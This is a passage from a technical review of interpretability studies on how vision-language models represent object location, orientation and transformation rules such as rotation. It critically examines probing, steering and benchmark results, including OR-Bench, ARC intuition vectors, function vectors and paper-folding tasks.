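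The control for this experiment is less convincing. Kang and colleagues changed the photo's colors instead of mirroring it, and got effects between −20 and 20 times the difference between the two runs. Colors have little to do with left and right, so the two runs have nearly the same score, and dividing by such a small difference makes the effect unstable, though they interpret this noise as a sign that the mirror experiment isolates spatial information.

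Next, they isolated the part of the activation that encodes location. They placed pictures of 55 objects, two at a time, on a 4-by-4 grid over random backgrounds, for a total of 86,400 images. For each object and each grid cell, they recorded the activation at the object's name. The location vector for column i and row j, which they call a spatial ID, is

Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [hₒ(i, j) − h̄ₒ]

where hₒ(i, j) is the activation at the name of object o when the object is in that cell, h̄ₒ is the average of this activation over all 16 cells, and N is the number of objects. Subtracting h̄ₒ removes whatever stays the same wherever the object is, such as the meaning of "dog". Averaging over objects removes what is peculiar to each one.

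Suppose there were only two cells and each activation had two numbers. If "dog" gives (5, 1) on the left and (5, 3) on the right, its average is (5, 2), and subtracting that leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). If "cup" gives (2, 6) and (2, 10), the same subtraction leaves (0, −2) and (0, 2). Averaging the results for the two objects gives the spatial IDs, (0, −1.5) for left and (0, 1.5) for right. The first number, which distinguished dogs from cups, is zero in both.

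In the real models, Kang and colleagues derived a horizontal and a vertical direction from the differences between cells, then projected the 16 vectors onto them. In the middle layers, the vectors formed an approximate 4-by-4 grid, with the word "left" closer to the cells on the left. But in some models the two directions were strongly correlated, so those models may not fully separate them.

Kang and colleagues also sketch how such vectors could arise. Assume that each patch vector is the sum of a content part and a part that depends only on the patch's position p, and that attention copies the vector of the object's patch to the object's name. Subtracting the average over positions cancels the content and leaves

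Δ(p) ≈ M(ψ(p) − ψ̄)

where ψ(p) is the code for position p, ψ̄ is the average code and M is a matrix that is fixed for each model. In line with this, a linear function of the position codes with only three dimensions accounted for about 85% or more of the variance in the spatial IDs. On this account, a spatial ID is little more than the address of a patch. It would not indicate which way the object at that address is facing.

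### Moving an object by changing its vector

Kang and colleagues also steered the models to test whether they use the grid found in their activations. In photos with one object to the left or right of another, they added the spatial ID for one side to the activation at an object's name and subtracted the ID for the opposite side. They counted a swap whenever this reversed which of the two answers the model gave a higher probability. Across 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, the median swap rate was just over 64%, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

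The noise rate is high because Kang and colleagues scaled each spatial ID to five times the length of the activation itself, which can easily disrupt a model. The comparison also slightly favors the spatial IDs, because the team reported the three layers where steering worked best and used the same layers for the noise. Still, a gap of about 35 points is too large for disruption alone to explain.

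Other checks suggest that the effect is specific to the axis being steered. In LLaVA, a widely studied open VLM, horizontal steering did not affect answers about "above" and "below", and vertical steering did not affect answers about "left" and "right". The effect also depends on which words the vectors are taken from and applied to. In a steering test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, vectors scored 72% when taken from and applied to object names, but 6% when taken from and applied to the words "left" and "right".

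For depth, however, LLaVA 1.5 7B seems to substitute height in the picture. The vectors that shifted its answers between "above" and "below" also shifted them between "in front" and "behind", although the paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "in front" or with "behind". This could seriously hamper 3D rotation, where the model would need to distinguish a block that moves up from one that moves away. Kang and colleagues report this test only for LLaVA, and newer models may do better.

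Incorrect spatial IDs also help explain wrong answers. When LLaVA 1.5 7B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got a left-or-right question wrong, their spatial IDs tended to be wrong too. Inserting the correct spatial IDs at the first layer raised LLaVA's accuracy on generated images by 13.4%. Llama had less room to improve and gained about 1% at most. Much of the difficulty, particularly for LLaVA, therefore lies in locating the objects, before any reasoning about them.

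### Location as a label

A model that encodes "green", "sphere" and "left" must also encode which of them belong together. Psychologists and AI researchers call this binding. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B a picture of, for example, a green sphere and a red cube. They told the model in text that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, then asked which item the sphere contains. To answer, the model must connect the sphere in the picture with "the green object" in the text.

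They hypothesized that each activation is the sum of a content vector and a binding vector, or binding ID, and that things that belong together have matching binding IDs. They estimated the difference between the two objects' binding IDs by comparing pictures in which the same object filled different roles. Swapping the binding IDs at the image tokens made the model give the other object's item almost every time, so accuracy fell from 100% to between 0% and 5%. Swapping them for both the objects and the items restored accuracy to between 95% and 100%, as expected if only the match matters. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

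At the image tokens, such a label may just be the object's location. The two objects were always in the same two places, and if the picture comes first, the label can't depend on the text that follows. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) supports this interpretation. It describes "position IDs", which VLMs use to label objects regardless of what the objects are. Some attention heads compute the position ID of the object in question, and others use it to retrieve that object's features.

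In a transformation task, this arrangement could let a model change an object's position without rebuilding its identity. But if the model also uses position to track which features belong to the object, moving the object might interfere with those features. None of these studies tested that.

### Spatial order in the background

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, asked where these models get position information. Their simplest pictures show three colored squares in a row or column, and a typical question is which color is to the left of the green square. They tested five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and give the most detail on Qwen2-VL-7B.

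They first examined the last token position, where the model produces its answer. Suppose the first picture shows red, green and blue squares, and the correct answer is the first square, red. In a second picture with other colors, the correct answer is the third square, black. When a vector from the second run is copied into the first, the answer should become black if the vector encodes the color, and blue if it encodes "the third square", because the third square in the first picture is blue. Copying at layers 0 to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22 the answer became blue, and from layer 23 on it became black. The model therefore identifies which square is meant before it retrieves the color.

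To find where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the projector's output tokens that covered the squares. The probes identified each square's place in the order almost perfectly. Their predictions for the empty background formed stripes. In a horizontal row, for example, the probes also classified background tokens above and below the left square as "left".

The background affected the answer. Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right positions using activations from a second picture, chosen so that the colors stayed the same and only the order information changed. Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the squares together with their background stripes did. Because the stripes include the squares, this does not show that the background would be enough by itself.

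The language model can also compute the order itself. When Cui and colleagues removed the order information from the image tokens, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33.3% expected from guessing. In this condition, swapping the squares' tokens alone did change the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. They conclude that the order information comes mainly from the vision encoder and that the language model provides a backup at the objects' own tokens.

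Cui and colleagues then tested photos, adding the probes' directions to every image token. Accuracy on spatial questions rose from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B. Random directions raised it to only 65% and 57%. However, the intervention as they define it adds the same vectors to every token, so those vectors cannot indicate where anything is. Directions from horizontal probes also corrected vertical mistakes almost as well as directions from vertical probes did (33% against 35%). The improvement is well supported, but the reason for it is unclear and may not be the amplified order information that Cui and colleagues describe.

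### Do the two accounts conflict?

Kang and colleagues conclude that models reason about location at the text tokens, while Cui and colleagues emphasize the image tokens, including those for empty background. These conclusions are mostly compatible. The vision encoder could produce the order information, as Cui and colleagues found, and attention could then carry it to the object's name, as Kang and colleagues found. In the mirror experiment, the image tokens also had a strong effect in the early layers.

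The two studies differ on where the object's location is encoded. The derivation by Kang and colleagues assumes that attention copies the location from the object's own patch. That assumption is too simple if much of the usable information is in the background, as Cui and colleagues found. Kang and colleagues present the derivation only as a minimal sketch, and the steering results don't depend on it.

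The two papers also use different kinds of question, and Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the kind of question affects the route visual information takes. The information reaches the last token position either straight from the image tokens (the direct route) or by way of the question's tokens (the text-mediated route).

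To see which route Qwen3-VL-4B uses, they ran it on two pictures with the same question but different answers. They copied the activations of the text tokens, apart from the last one, from one run into the other at every layer. The image tokens and the text tokens then supported different answers. This is how often the model's answer agreed with the text tokens:

| Task | Generated shapes | Photos |
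| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relating one object's position to another's | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating one object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

So the model used the direct route to recognize objects and the text-mediated route to relate them. The route it used to locate a single object depended on the pictures, perhaps because photos contain other objects and the model first has to find the right one. Object recognition relied more on the text tokens when the prompt listed the possible answers. Salazar and colleagues found similar routes in other model families and in Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters.

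The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them. Kang and colleagues asked whether one object is to the left or right of another, which is a relation between two objects. Cui and colleagues mostly asked for the color of a square. The model has to use a spatial relation to find the right square, but the color is a feature of that one object.

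Salazar and colleagues also show that removing a route can mislead researchers about what a model normally does. Recognition normally uses the direct route, yet preventing the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect on accuracy, because the model used the text-mediated route instead. Even when the researchers replaced the picture with noise and supplied only the text activations from the original run, accuracy was between 82% and 100%. This is a good reason for studies of rotation to copy activations between runs as well as ablate them.

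### Orientation in complete VLMs

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, compared orientation directly with other properties. They tested five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. Using a driving simulator, they generated street scenes that were identical except for one property:

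- whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present
- how many there are, from zero to four
- which of a truck's turn signals is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on
- whether a pedestrian or bicycle is moving to the left or the right

They trained linear probes at every layer of the vision encoder and the language model, and tested them on scenes from a different simulated town. For each spatial property, they used two versions of the activations. The first is the average of all the image-token vectors. This discards the layout, so a probe can succeed only if individual vectors already encode the property. The second keeps separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, so a probe could also predict a bicycle's direction from the side its front wheel is on.

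In the language model, the probes also received the activation at the last token position. Theodoridis and colleagues call a property explicitly encoded if a probe can decode it without the layout, and implicitly encoded if a probe can decode it only with the layout.

Presence was explicit, and probes could decode it almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the encoder onward, at distances of up to 20 meters. In the encoder, probes could decode the turn signal only with the layout, and mainly at short distances. In one or two middle layers of the language model, however, the probe's score without the layout jumped from about 10% to 90% of the way from guessing to perfect. The language model had apparently converted the layout into an explicit "left" or "right".

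The pedestrian's orientation showed no such jump. At 5 meters, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL kept enough of the layout for a probe to partly decode the orientation, but the language model did not make it explicit. Results were better at close range for the bicycle, which is larger, but at 20 meters or more the probes did no better than chance for either the pedestrian or the bicycle. Steering gave the same ranking. Adding a probe's direction could change a model's description from one person to none, or from a left turn signal to a right one, but it did not work for orientation.

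The poor results on orientation are striking because the task is about as easy as an orientation task can be, with only two options that are close to mirror images of each other in the picture. This is equivalent to identifying one of the two labels that make up the letter F's state, with no rotation to deal with. Precision is also a problem. In the turntable photos of Wang and colleagues, probes on the vision encoder did worse at recovering the exact angle between two views than at detecting a rotation.

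These results don't contradict those of Mason and colleagues, who decoded handedness from averaged patches using a nonlinear classifier and pictures that showed little besides the objects. The evidence is mixed on whether VLMs lose orientation because they use only the encoder's last layer. The two best models for orientation were Qwen3-VL, which passes on features from four layers of its encoder, and Ovis2.5, which uses only the last layer.

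The study tested only small models, used only simulated scenes for orientation, and relied on linear probes, which can miss information encoded in another format. Theodoridis and colleagues also found that a model can answer incorrectly even when the information it needs is decodable. With the truck 5 meters away, a probe at the last position of InternVL3.5 could identify the active turn signal almost perfectly, while the model's answers were close to chance. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the information is not linearly decodable at the last layer. A model that fails to rotate an F could have either problem before it gets to the rotation.

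### No object changes

In all these experiments, the picture already shows the correct state, so no model has to work out what an object would look like after a change. Even the pairs that Mason and colleagues used include both views, and a separate classifier compares them.

Kang and colleagues found vectors at object names that encode when an object appears in a video. Steering with these vectors shifted answers between "before" and "after", but the vectors don't describe how the object's shape or orientation changes.

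In some experiments, the researchers changed an object's encoded position partway through a run, by steering or by copying activations from another run. The models' answers show that later layers can use an updated position, but not that the models can compute one from an instruction.

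## Whether the model represents the transformation rule

A model that works out a new state from an instruction needs a transformation rule as well as a starting state. "Representing the rule" can mean at least three things. A model encodes the name of an operation if its activations distinguish "rotate" from "mirror". It encodes the relation between two pictures if its activations indicate a 90° turn when it sees an F before and after that turn. It represents the operation as a function if it can work out the rotated version of any shape, including an unfamiliar one, without seeing the result.

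A model is almost certain to encode the rule's name when the prompt contains it, as in the text-only task of Yang and colleagues. Relations and functions are harder to encode, and a model could encode one without the other, just as many people can recognize a familiar tune in a different key but can't transpose one themselves.

### A test for the function

Write f(s) for the activation vector that a picture of shape s produces, and g·s for the shape after operation g. In the simplest case, each operation corresponds to a fixed matrix ρ(g) that turns the vector for the old state into the vector for the new one:

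f(g·s) ≈ ρ(g) f(s)

The researcher fits ρ(g) on some shapes and tests it on others. The matrices must also combine in the same way as the operations:

ρ(g) ρ(h) ≈ ρ(gh)

where gh means doing h first and then g. Mathematicians call an encoding with these properties equivariant.

Suppose the activations encode the orientation of an ordinary F as two numbers, (cos a, sin a), where a is its clockwise angle from upright. An upright F is (1, 0) and an F at 90° is (0, 1). The map for R turns (x, y) into (−y, x), whatever the starting angle. Applying it twice gives (−x, −y), the same as a half turn, and applying it four times returns (x, y). The map for M turns (x, y) into (x, −y) and also switches the label for mirroring. The order of the maps matters, as it does for the transformations themselves. Turning and then mirroring an upright F gives (0, −1), while mirroring and then turning it gives (0,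 1).

Many studies represent an operation more simply, as a single vector calculated by subtracting the average activation before the operation from the average after it. No such vector can represent a rotation for every starting angle. In the two-number code, a quarter turn adds (−1, 1) to an upright F but (1, −1) to an F at 180°, and the average change over all four starting angles is zero. Other codes have the same problem because four quarter turns return the F to its starting angle. Adding the vector four times would therefore have to change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero.

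Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a linear map between activations of 4,000 numbers is a matrix with 16 million entries. A researcher would have to fit the map in a low-dimensional subspace of the activations or use many shapes, then check that its error on new shapes is well below the error from predicting no change.

Passing the test would not show that the model represents the rule. Raw pixels would pass without any model, because a quarter turn of a square picture rearranges its pixels by a matrix that is the same for every shape, and multiplying the matrices for successive turns gives exactly the matrix for the combined turn. Also, f(g·s) comes from a picture of the object after the turn, so the model doesn't have to work out the turn itself. To show that a VLM applies the map, a researcher would have to find ρ(g)f(s) in a run where the model received only the original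 picture and the instruction. Failing the test wouldn't be conclusive either, because the model could apply the rule nonlinearly.

None of the experiments below runs the whole test on a VLM. Most are about relations between pictures, or about vectors that select an operation.

### Judging how far an object has turned

Wang and colleagues took the turntable photos they probed from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests the relation between two pictures in detail. It has 2,109 questions about 73 objects, with photos at every 5° of a full turn. The objects rotate only about their vertical axis, and the angle between two photos is always measured the shorter way round, from 0° to 180°. Wang and colleagues left out objects that look the same from several sides, such as round vases. They tested nine open VLMs and three commercial ones, and five people each answered 628 of the questions.

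| Task | Guessing | Nine open models, average | GPT-5.4 | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 39.2% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it below, equal to or above 90°? | 33.3% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Choose the exact angle from nine | 11.1% | 19.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Give the exact angle as a number | 11.1% | 21.3% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
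| Find the front, back, left or right view | 33.3% | 49.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Which of two pairs has the larger turn? | 33.3% | 39.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Find the view after a stated turn | 25.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 87.2% |

Only the last task requires the model to apply the transformation rule. The model sees one photo, reads an instruction such as "turn the object 150° clockwise", and picks the result from four photos. The open models did little better than guessing.

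The high scores for detecting a turn don't show that models represent rotation. When the object has not turned, the benchmark shows the same photo twice, so a model only has to notice whether the two pictures are identical.

The answers about exact angles suggest that the models do little more than this. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B choose from nine angles. The models picked 0°, 90° or 180° in 91.8% to 99.6% of cases, although those angles were correct only a third of the time. Wang and colleagues call this canonical-angle collapse. It was just as strong without the pictures (97.5% to 100%), so the models seem mostly to default to round numbers when asked about rotation. GPT-5.4 picked those three angles less often, in 68.9% of cases.

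The three models answered 90° far more often than any other angle, in 67% to 75% of their answers. Those 90° answers were right only 12.9% of the time, barely more than the 11.1% of pairs that really were at 90°. The models were therefore not rounding a good estimate, which would have turned 30° into 0° and 150° into 180°. People got only 56.5% of the exact angles right, but their mistakes were typically close, such as 45° for 30°.

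A model that answered 0° when the two pictures were identical and 90° otherwise would score 22.2%, because it would be right on two of the nine equally common angles. Three of the nine open models scored exactly 22.2%, and only one scored higher.

### Does the model know the angle without using it?

Wang and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that VLMs encode more about the angle than their answers show, because linear probes classify turns as small, medium or large more accurately than the models' own answers do. The top-layer probes, which read the same vector as the model's readout, scored 17.3 to 19.2 points higher than the answers on the chance-adjusted scale, or about 12 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. On the exact angle, probes and answers were within 1.4 points of each other.

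The comparison favors the probe, so it doesn't establish that the model represents the approximate angle but fails to use it. In each round of testing, Wang and colleagues trained the probe on about 194 labeled examples from the benchmark, while the model answered without any. From those examples the probe can learn where "small" ends and "medium" begins on these particular photos, and that all three answers are equally common. The model also has to convert its answer into an option letter, which the probe doesn't, and the order of the options changes from question to question.

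A fair comparison would give the model the same labeled examples. The simplest way would be to add a separate constant to its score for each of the three answers, fitting the constants on the probe's training set. If that closed the gap, the model's only problem would be a bias toward some answers. Labeled examples could also go in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried five worked examples, which raised the average over all eight tasks by 1.4 to 5.5 points, but five is far fewer than 194.

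Identical pictures are a problem here too, because turns of 0° count as small and make up a third of that category. Answering "small" for identical pictures and "medium" for everything else would get 44.4% right, or 16.7 on the adjusted scale. The probe for InternVL3.5-8B scored 15.4, so its lead of 17.3 points over the model's answers, which were slightly worse than guessing, could arise without any information about the size of a turn. The other two probes scored considerably higher than 16.7, and their results are harder to dismiss.

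The probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a different photo collection lacked the advantage of practicing on the benchmark itself, although they still had 972 labeled pairs to learn from. The scores below are on the adjusted scale:

| Model | Small, medium or large: answer | Probe | Below, equal to or above 90°: answer | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.1 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 32.1 |
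| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3 | 16.0 | 6.2 | 21.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.9 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 14.2 |

On the first task, the lead for Qwen2.5-VL-7B shrinks to 3.7 points, a difference of six pairs out of 243, and no probe is far above 16.7. The second task provides better evidence. Even if a quarter of its "below 90°" pairs were identical pictures, detecting them would add only 12.5 points, but the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B scored 32.1. So at least one model's final activations probably contain usable angle information that its answers don't reflect.

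The image tokens also contain more information than any of these probes recovered. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language side of Qwen3-VL-8B on 900,000 labeled pairs, and the model's accuracy at telling small, medium and large turns apart rose from 40.7% to 85.2%, close to the human score. The vision encoder and projector did not change, so the image tokens must already have contained enough information to work out the answer.

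But this doesn't show that the original model had computed the angle. The photos contain the information needed to find it, so fine-tuning may have taught the language model a computation that it didn't perform before. The other scores support this explanation. If fine-tuning had merely given the model access to an angle it already represented, it should have helped with every question about angles. But accuracy at comparing a turn with 90° rose by only 4.6 points, to 41.6%, and accuracy at finding the view after a stated turn fell from 32.8% to 20.3%, which is below chance. The model apparently learned to sort pairs into categories but learned little about rotation in general.

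### Giving the model a cue

Wang and colleagues' method, RotationCue, leaves the VLM unchanged and adds a separate decoder. The decoder takes vectors from layer 8 of the vision encoder for two pictures and predicts whether they show the same object, whether it has turned, and whether the turn is small, medium or large. The system adds these predictions to the prompt as three short lines of text before the VLM answers. Wang and colleagues trained the decoder on 1.2 million pairs from two other image collections.

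With the cue, the average over the eight tasks rose by 11.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 12.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.9 for InternVL3.5-8B. All three models improved on every task. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 58.0%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 54.4%. The share of answers at 0°, 90° or 180° fell to between 59.3% and 78.6%.

The controls show that the content of the cue matters. Cues from the wrong example slightly lowered the scores, and cues that the VLM generated itself in the same format added 1.8 to 4.8 points, much less than the decoder's cues did.

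Asking the model to state the angle range before answering helped little in Wang and colleagues' tests, which counts against the idea that the model already represents the angle. The useful information came from a nonlinear decoder trained on over a million labeled examples, using features from an early layer of the vision encoder. Training a decoder on another encoder's features, or on raw pixels, would show how much of the decoder's benefit depends on the VLM's own representations.

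The cue also makes some of the tasks easier by letting models answer without rotating anything. A model can tell whether a turn is small, medium or large by copying the cue, and the models' accuracy on this task (60.5% to 66.7%) was close to the decoder's accuracy on its validation pairs. When asked to find the view after a 150° turn, the model receives a cue for each candidate and can look for one labeled "large". Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 32.8% to 49.0% on this task, but it may have done so without imagining any object from a new angle.

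The models still made many errors when the cues were correct. When Wang and colleagues replaced the decoder's prediction with the true range, the three models' average accuracies were between 59.6% and 65.3%, compared with 81.8% for people given no cues.

### Rules as differences between pictures

Vision encoders can capture much more about the relation between two pictures when the pictures are simple and the changes are distinctive. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) studied two encoders, DINOv3 and MAE, with no language model attached. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The study used puzzles from ARC, a test in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid.

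Their method is to subtract the encoder's vector for the input grid from its vector for the output grid. Averaged over the K example pairs of a puzzle, this gives what they call an intuition vector:

v = (1/K) Σᵢ [E(yᵢ) − E(xᵢ)]

where E is the encoder, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its output. Nothing in this step involves training.

To test whether such differences identify a rule, Haim and McNamee generated 500 pairs for each of 794 ARC tasks. They computed each pair's difference vector and assigned it to the task with the closest average vector, leaving that pair out of the average. The assignment was correct for 87.2% of pairs with DINOv3 and 86.9% with MAE, compared with 0.13% for guessing. An untrained network with the same architecture as DINOv3 scored 38.3%, and raw pixels, randomly compressed to the same number of dimensions, scored 43.9%. So pixels are enough to recognize many of the tasks,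 but training roughly doubles the accuracy.

Encoders could use color as a shortcut, because many ARC tasks always use the same colors. Haim and McNamee therefore randomly swapped the nine colors other than black, making the same swaps in both grids of a pair. When they recolored only the test pair, the trained encoders' accuracy fell to about 59%. When they also recolored the reference pairs at random, which made color uninformative, accuracy recovered to between 75.5% and 77.5%. Recoloring the reference pairs raised accuracy by less than 3 points for the untrained network and the pixels. The trained encoders evidently capture something about the transformation that doesn't depend on its colors.

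This is good evidence that the vectors encode relations, but weaker evidence that they encode rules in general, because one program generated all the pairs for a task, and the grids in a task may resemble each other in layout and size. The experiment also didn't test whether the same rule would produce the same vector when applied to a completely different kind of grid.

Haim and McNamee came closer to testing the function. They added a puzzle's intuition vector to the vector for a new input, then looked for the nearest output among 1,782 candidates. On ARC's first evaluation set, this found the right grid 61% to 63% of the time with trained encoders, about 31 percentage points more than searching from the input alone. The gain was about 16 points with untrained networks and 4 with pixels. With 368,442 candidates, the trained encoders still gained the most, but pixels did about as well overall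 because they were more accurate when searching from the input alone.

Producing the output is much harder than finding it in a list. Haim and McNamee trained an image generator that receives the new input and the intuition vector. Without further training, it solved 10.8% of 120 held-out puzzles exactly. After brief training on each puzzle's own examples, it solved 47.1%. On the harder second version of ARC, it solved at most 0.8% without this extra training and at most 4.4% with it.

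The generator depends on the vector. With the vector set to zero, 88% of the generator's outputs were exact copies of the input, and with another puzzle's vector, it changed the grid in the wrong way. But the vector only indicates what kind of change to make. The generator, which has over 600 million parameters and learned from 166,503 tasks, has to carry out the change. It also needed a separate token for the grids' orientation.

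A smaller experiment shows why a single vector is not enough. Haim and McNamee placed one colored cell on an empty grid and measured how DINOv3's vector changed when they moved the cell, recolored it or did both. The sum of the average vectors for moving and recoloring predicted the combined change well, with a cosine similarity of 0.948, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

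Then they added five other cells to the grid. When a cell moved among others of its own color, the resulting vector had a similarity of only 0.239 to the empty-grid vector. Using the empty-grid vectors to predict a combined move and recoloring gave a larger error than predicting no change. Vectors measured on the same crowded grid still added up almost perfectly (0.998).

The same operation changes the activations differently depending on what else is in the picture. The model therefore fails the simpler test, in which each operation adds a fixed vector, but does not necessarily fail the strict test, in which each operation applies a fixed matrix. A fixed matrix changes the activations by ρ(g)f(s) − f(s), which depends on s, so some variation is expected. The natural next experiment would be to fit a matrix to moves on some crowded grids and test it on others.

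### Vectors that select a task

Researchers have found vectors in language models and VLMs that seem to make the model carry out an operation on new inputs. The best-known demonstration in VLMs is by Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They gave a model five text examples of a task, such as naming the color of a food, and saved the activation at the token just before an answer is due, which they call a task vector. They then showed the model a picture of another food with no instructions and inserted the vector at the same layer and position.

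The model Idefics2 answered correctly 51% of the time across six tasks when given a vector derived from text examples. It scored 18% when the same examples appeared in the prompt before the picture, and about 1% without examples or a vector. A vector from the language model on which Idefics2 is based worked just as well (52%), even though that model had never received images.

So a VLM can have a representation of a task that is separate from any particular example and works for both words and pictures. The vector does more than encode a name, because it changes what the model does with an input. However, all six tasks involve looking up facts, such as a country's capital or an animal's Latin name. The vector can't contain every country's capital, so it presumably selects an ability the rest of the model already has.

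That matters for rotation, because the model may have no rotation ability to select. The open models in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, for example, almost never correctly predicted what a short string would look like upside down. A vector that represents "rotate by 180°" would be of little use to a model that can't carry out the rotation.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides evidence for this in text-only models. Nadaf tested function vectors, which are closely related to task vectors, on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A function vector is the average activation for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. Adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt steers the model toward the task. The better a model did on a task without steering, the better the vector worked, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 across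 the models.

One of Nadaf's tasks, spelling a word backward, resembles a mirror operation, though none of the tasks is spatial. Steering worked poorly on this task, with accuracy between 2.8% and 39.3% depending on the model, compared with 82.3% to 98.2% on the past-tense task.

Nadaf's main finding is that function vectors can work even when the logit lens fails to decode the answer. Nadaf counted steering as successful if it produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time, and the lens as successful if the correct answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at one or more layers. Steering succeeded where the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in only three. In the most striking case, steering made Llama 3.1 8B name the right capital 88.0% of the time, while the lens's success rate never exceeded 5.6%.

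A small neural network probe, with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. No method Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually of up to five tokens, while the lens had to rank the answer's first token highly at a single position. A model that writes "the city of" before naming the capital would pass the steering test but fail the lens test. The lens also read activations from runs without steering. When Nadaf applied it to steered runs of the same model, it found the right capital at most 7.8% of the time, though the same difference in scoring applies.

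When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the lens, the top 50 tokens were mostly unrelated to any correct answer, even for vectors that steered the model almost perfectly. The vectors also worked best when added in early layers, well before the lens could detect an answer, if it ever did. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode an instruction to compute something, not the result. If VLMs have similar vectors for rotating or mirroring, a researcher who looks only for words such as "rotate" or "left" could miss them. Steering would be a better way to search for them, provided the model can do the operation.

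### Identifying an operation and carrying it out

Behavioral tests suggest that models are better at identifying an operation than at carrying it out. *Do Vision-Language Models Rotate in Mind?*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, tests both abilities on the same materials with a benchmark called TransformEval. In one version of each question, the model is shown an object and a description of two operations, such as a rotation followed by a move of three squares, and picks the resulting picture. In the other, it is shown the object before and after and picks the operations. Every question has four options, and each of the three types of material has 300 examples.

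| Material | Gemini 2.5 Pro: result | Operations | GPT-4o: result | Operations | Humans: result | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes on a grid | 47.2% | 71.3% | 28.7% | 60.1% | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| 3D chains of cubes | 29.8% | 54.9% | 24.7% | 43.1% | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| Scenes with several objects | 25.1% | 33.7% | 18.5% | 22.6% | 91.6% | 80.3% |

Both models were better at identifying the operations, and people were better at predicting the result. Four small and medium-sized open models showed a weaker version of the larger models' pattern. The paper attributes the difference to people simulating the change, while models match patterns they have learned to associate with words like "rotate". All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

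The pattern fits the idea that a model can encode a relation without representing the function, but it may also partly reflect difficulty comparing five pictures at once. A model that can identify the operations between two pictures could predict the result by comparing the starting picture with each of the four options and picking the one that matches the description. Trouble making these comparisons may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 60.1% on identifying the operations but only 28.7% on predicting the result.

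The options for the flat shapes also let a model reject one wrong picture without rotating anything. Of the three wrong pictures, one leaves out the move, one moves the shape in the opposite direction and one has the wrong angle, so the shape is at the correct angle in all but one of the four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong angle only 6.7% of the time, but got the move wrong 46.1% of the time. This could mean that models neglect moves and concentrate on rotations, as the paper argues, but it could equally mean that the angle was easy to guess.

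*MentalBlackboard* avoids this problem because it has no answer options. The model sees a square sheet of paper folded up to four times, sometimes with rotations in between, and then punched. It has to list the unfolding steps and give the shape, size, location and direction of every hole in the unfolded sheet. The benchmark scores the steps and the holes separately, so it can show whether a model that states the right operations also applies them correctly.

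| Model | Format | All steps correct | All holes correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Video | 24.3% | 8.0% |
| o3 | Images | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| o3 | Text | 25.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Video | 16.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Images | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Text | 15.2% | 17.5% |

With video, o3 listed the right steps about three times as often as it found the right holes. So in at least 16% of the problems, it listed every step correctly but got the holes wrong.

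A rotation changes how the paper has to unfold, so listing the steps takes more than reversing the folds. If someone folds the top edge down and then turns the sheet 90° counterclockwise, the flap has to open from right to left. In the notation of the strict test, undoing a fold h after a rotation g means applying gh⁻¹g⁻¹, which combines the two operations. Rotations made both the steps and the holes harder for o3 to get right.

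Another task in the same benchmark shows a folded and punched sheet with its unfolded result, then a second sheet with the same folds and a hole that differs in one property, such as its size. The model has to describe the second result, and o3 got about 71% right. When the size or shape changes, the model only has to copy the pattern of holes from the first result and alter that property. A good score on these items therefore requires carrying over a relation from one example to another, but not unfolding the sheet.

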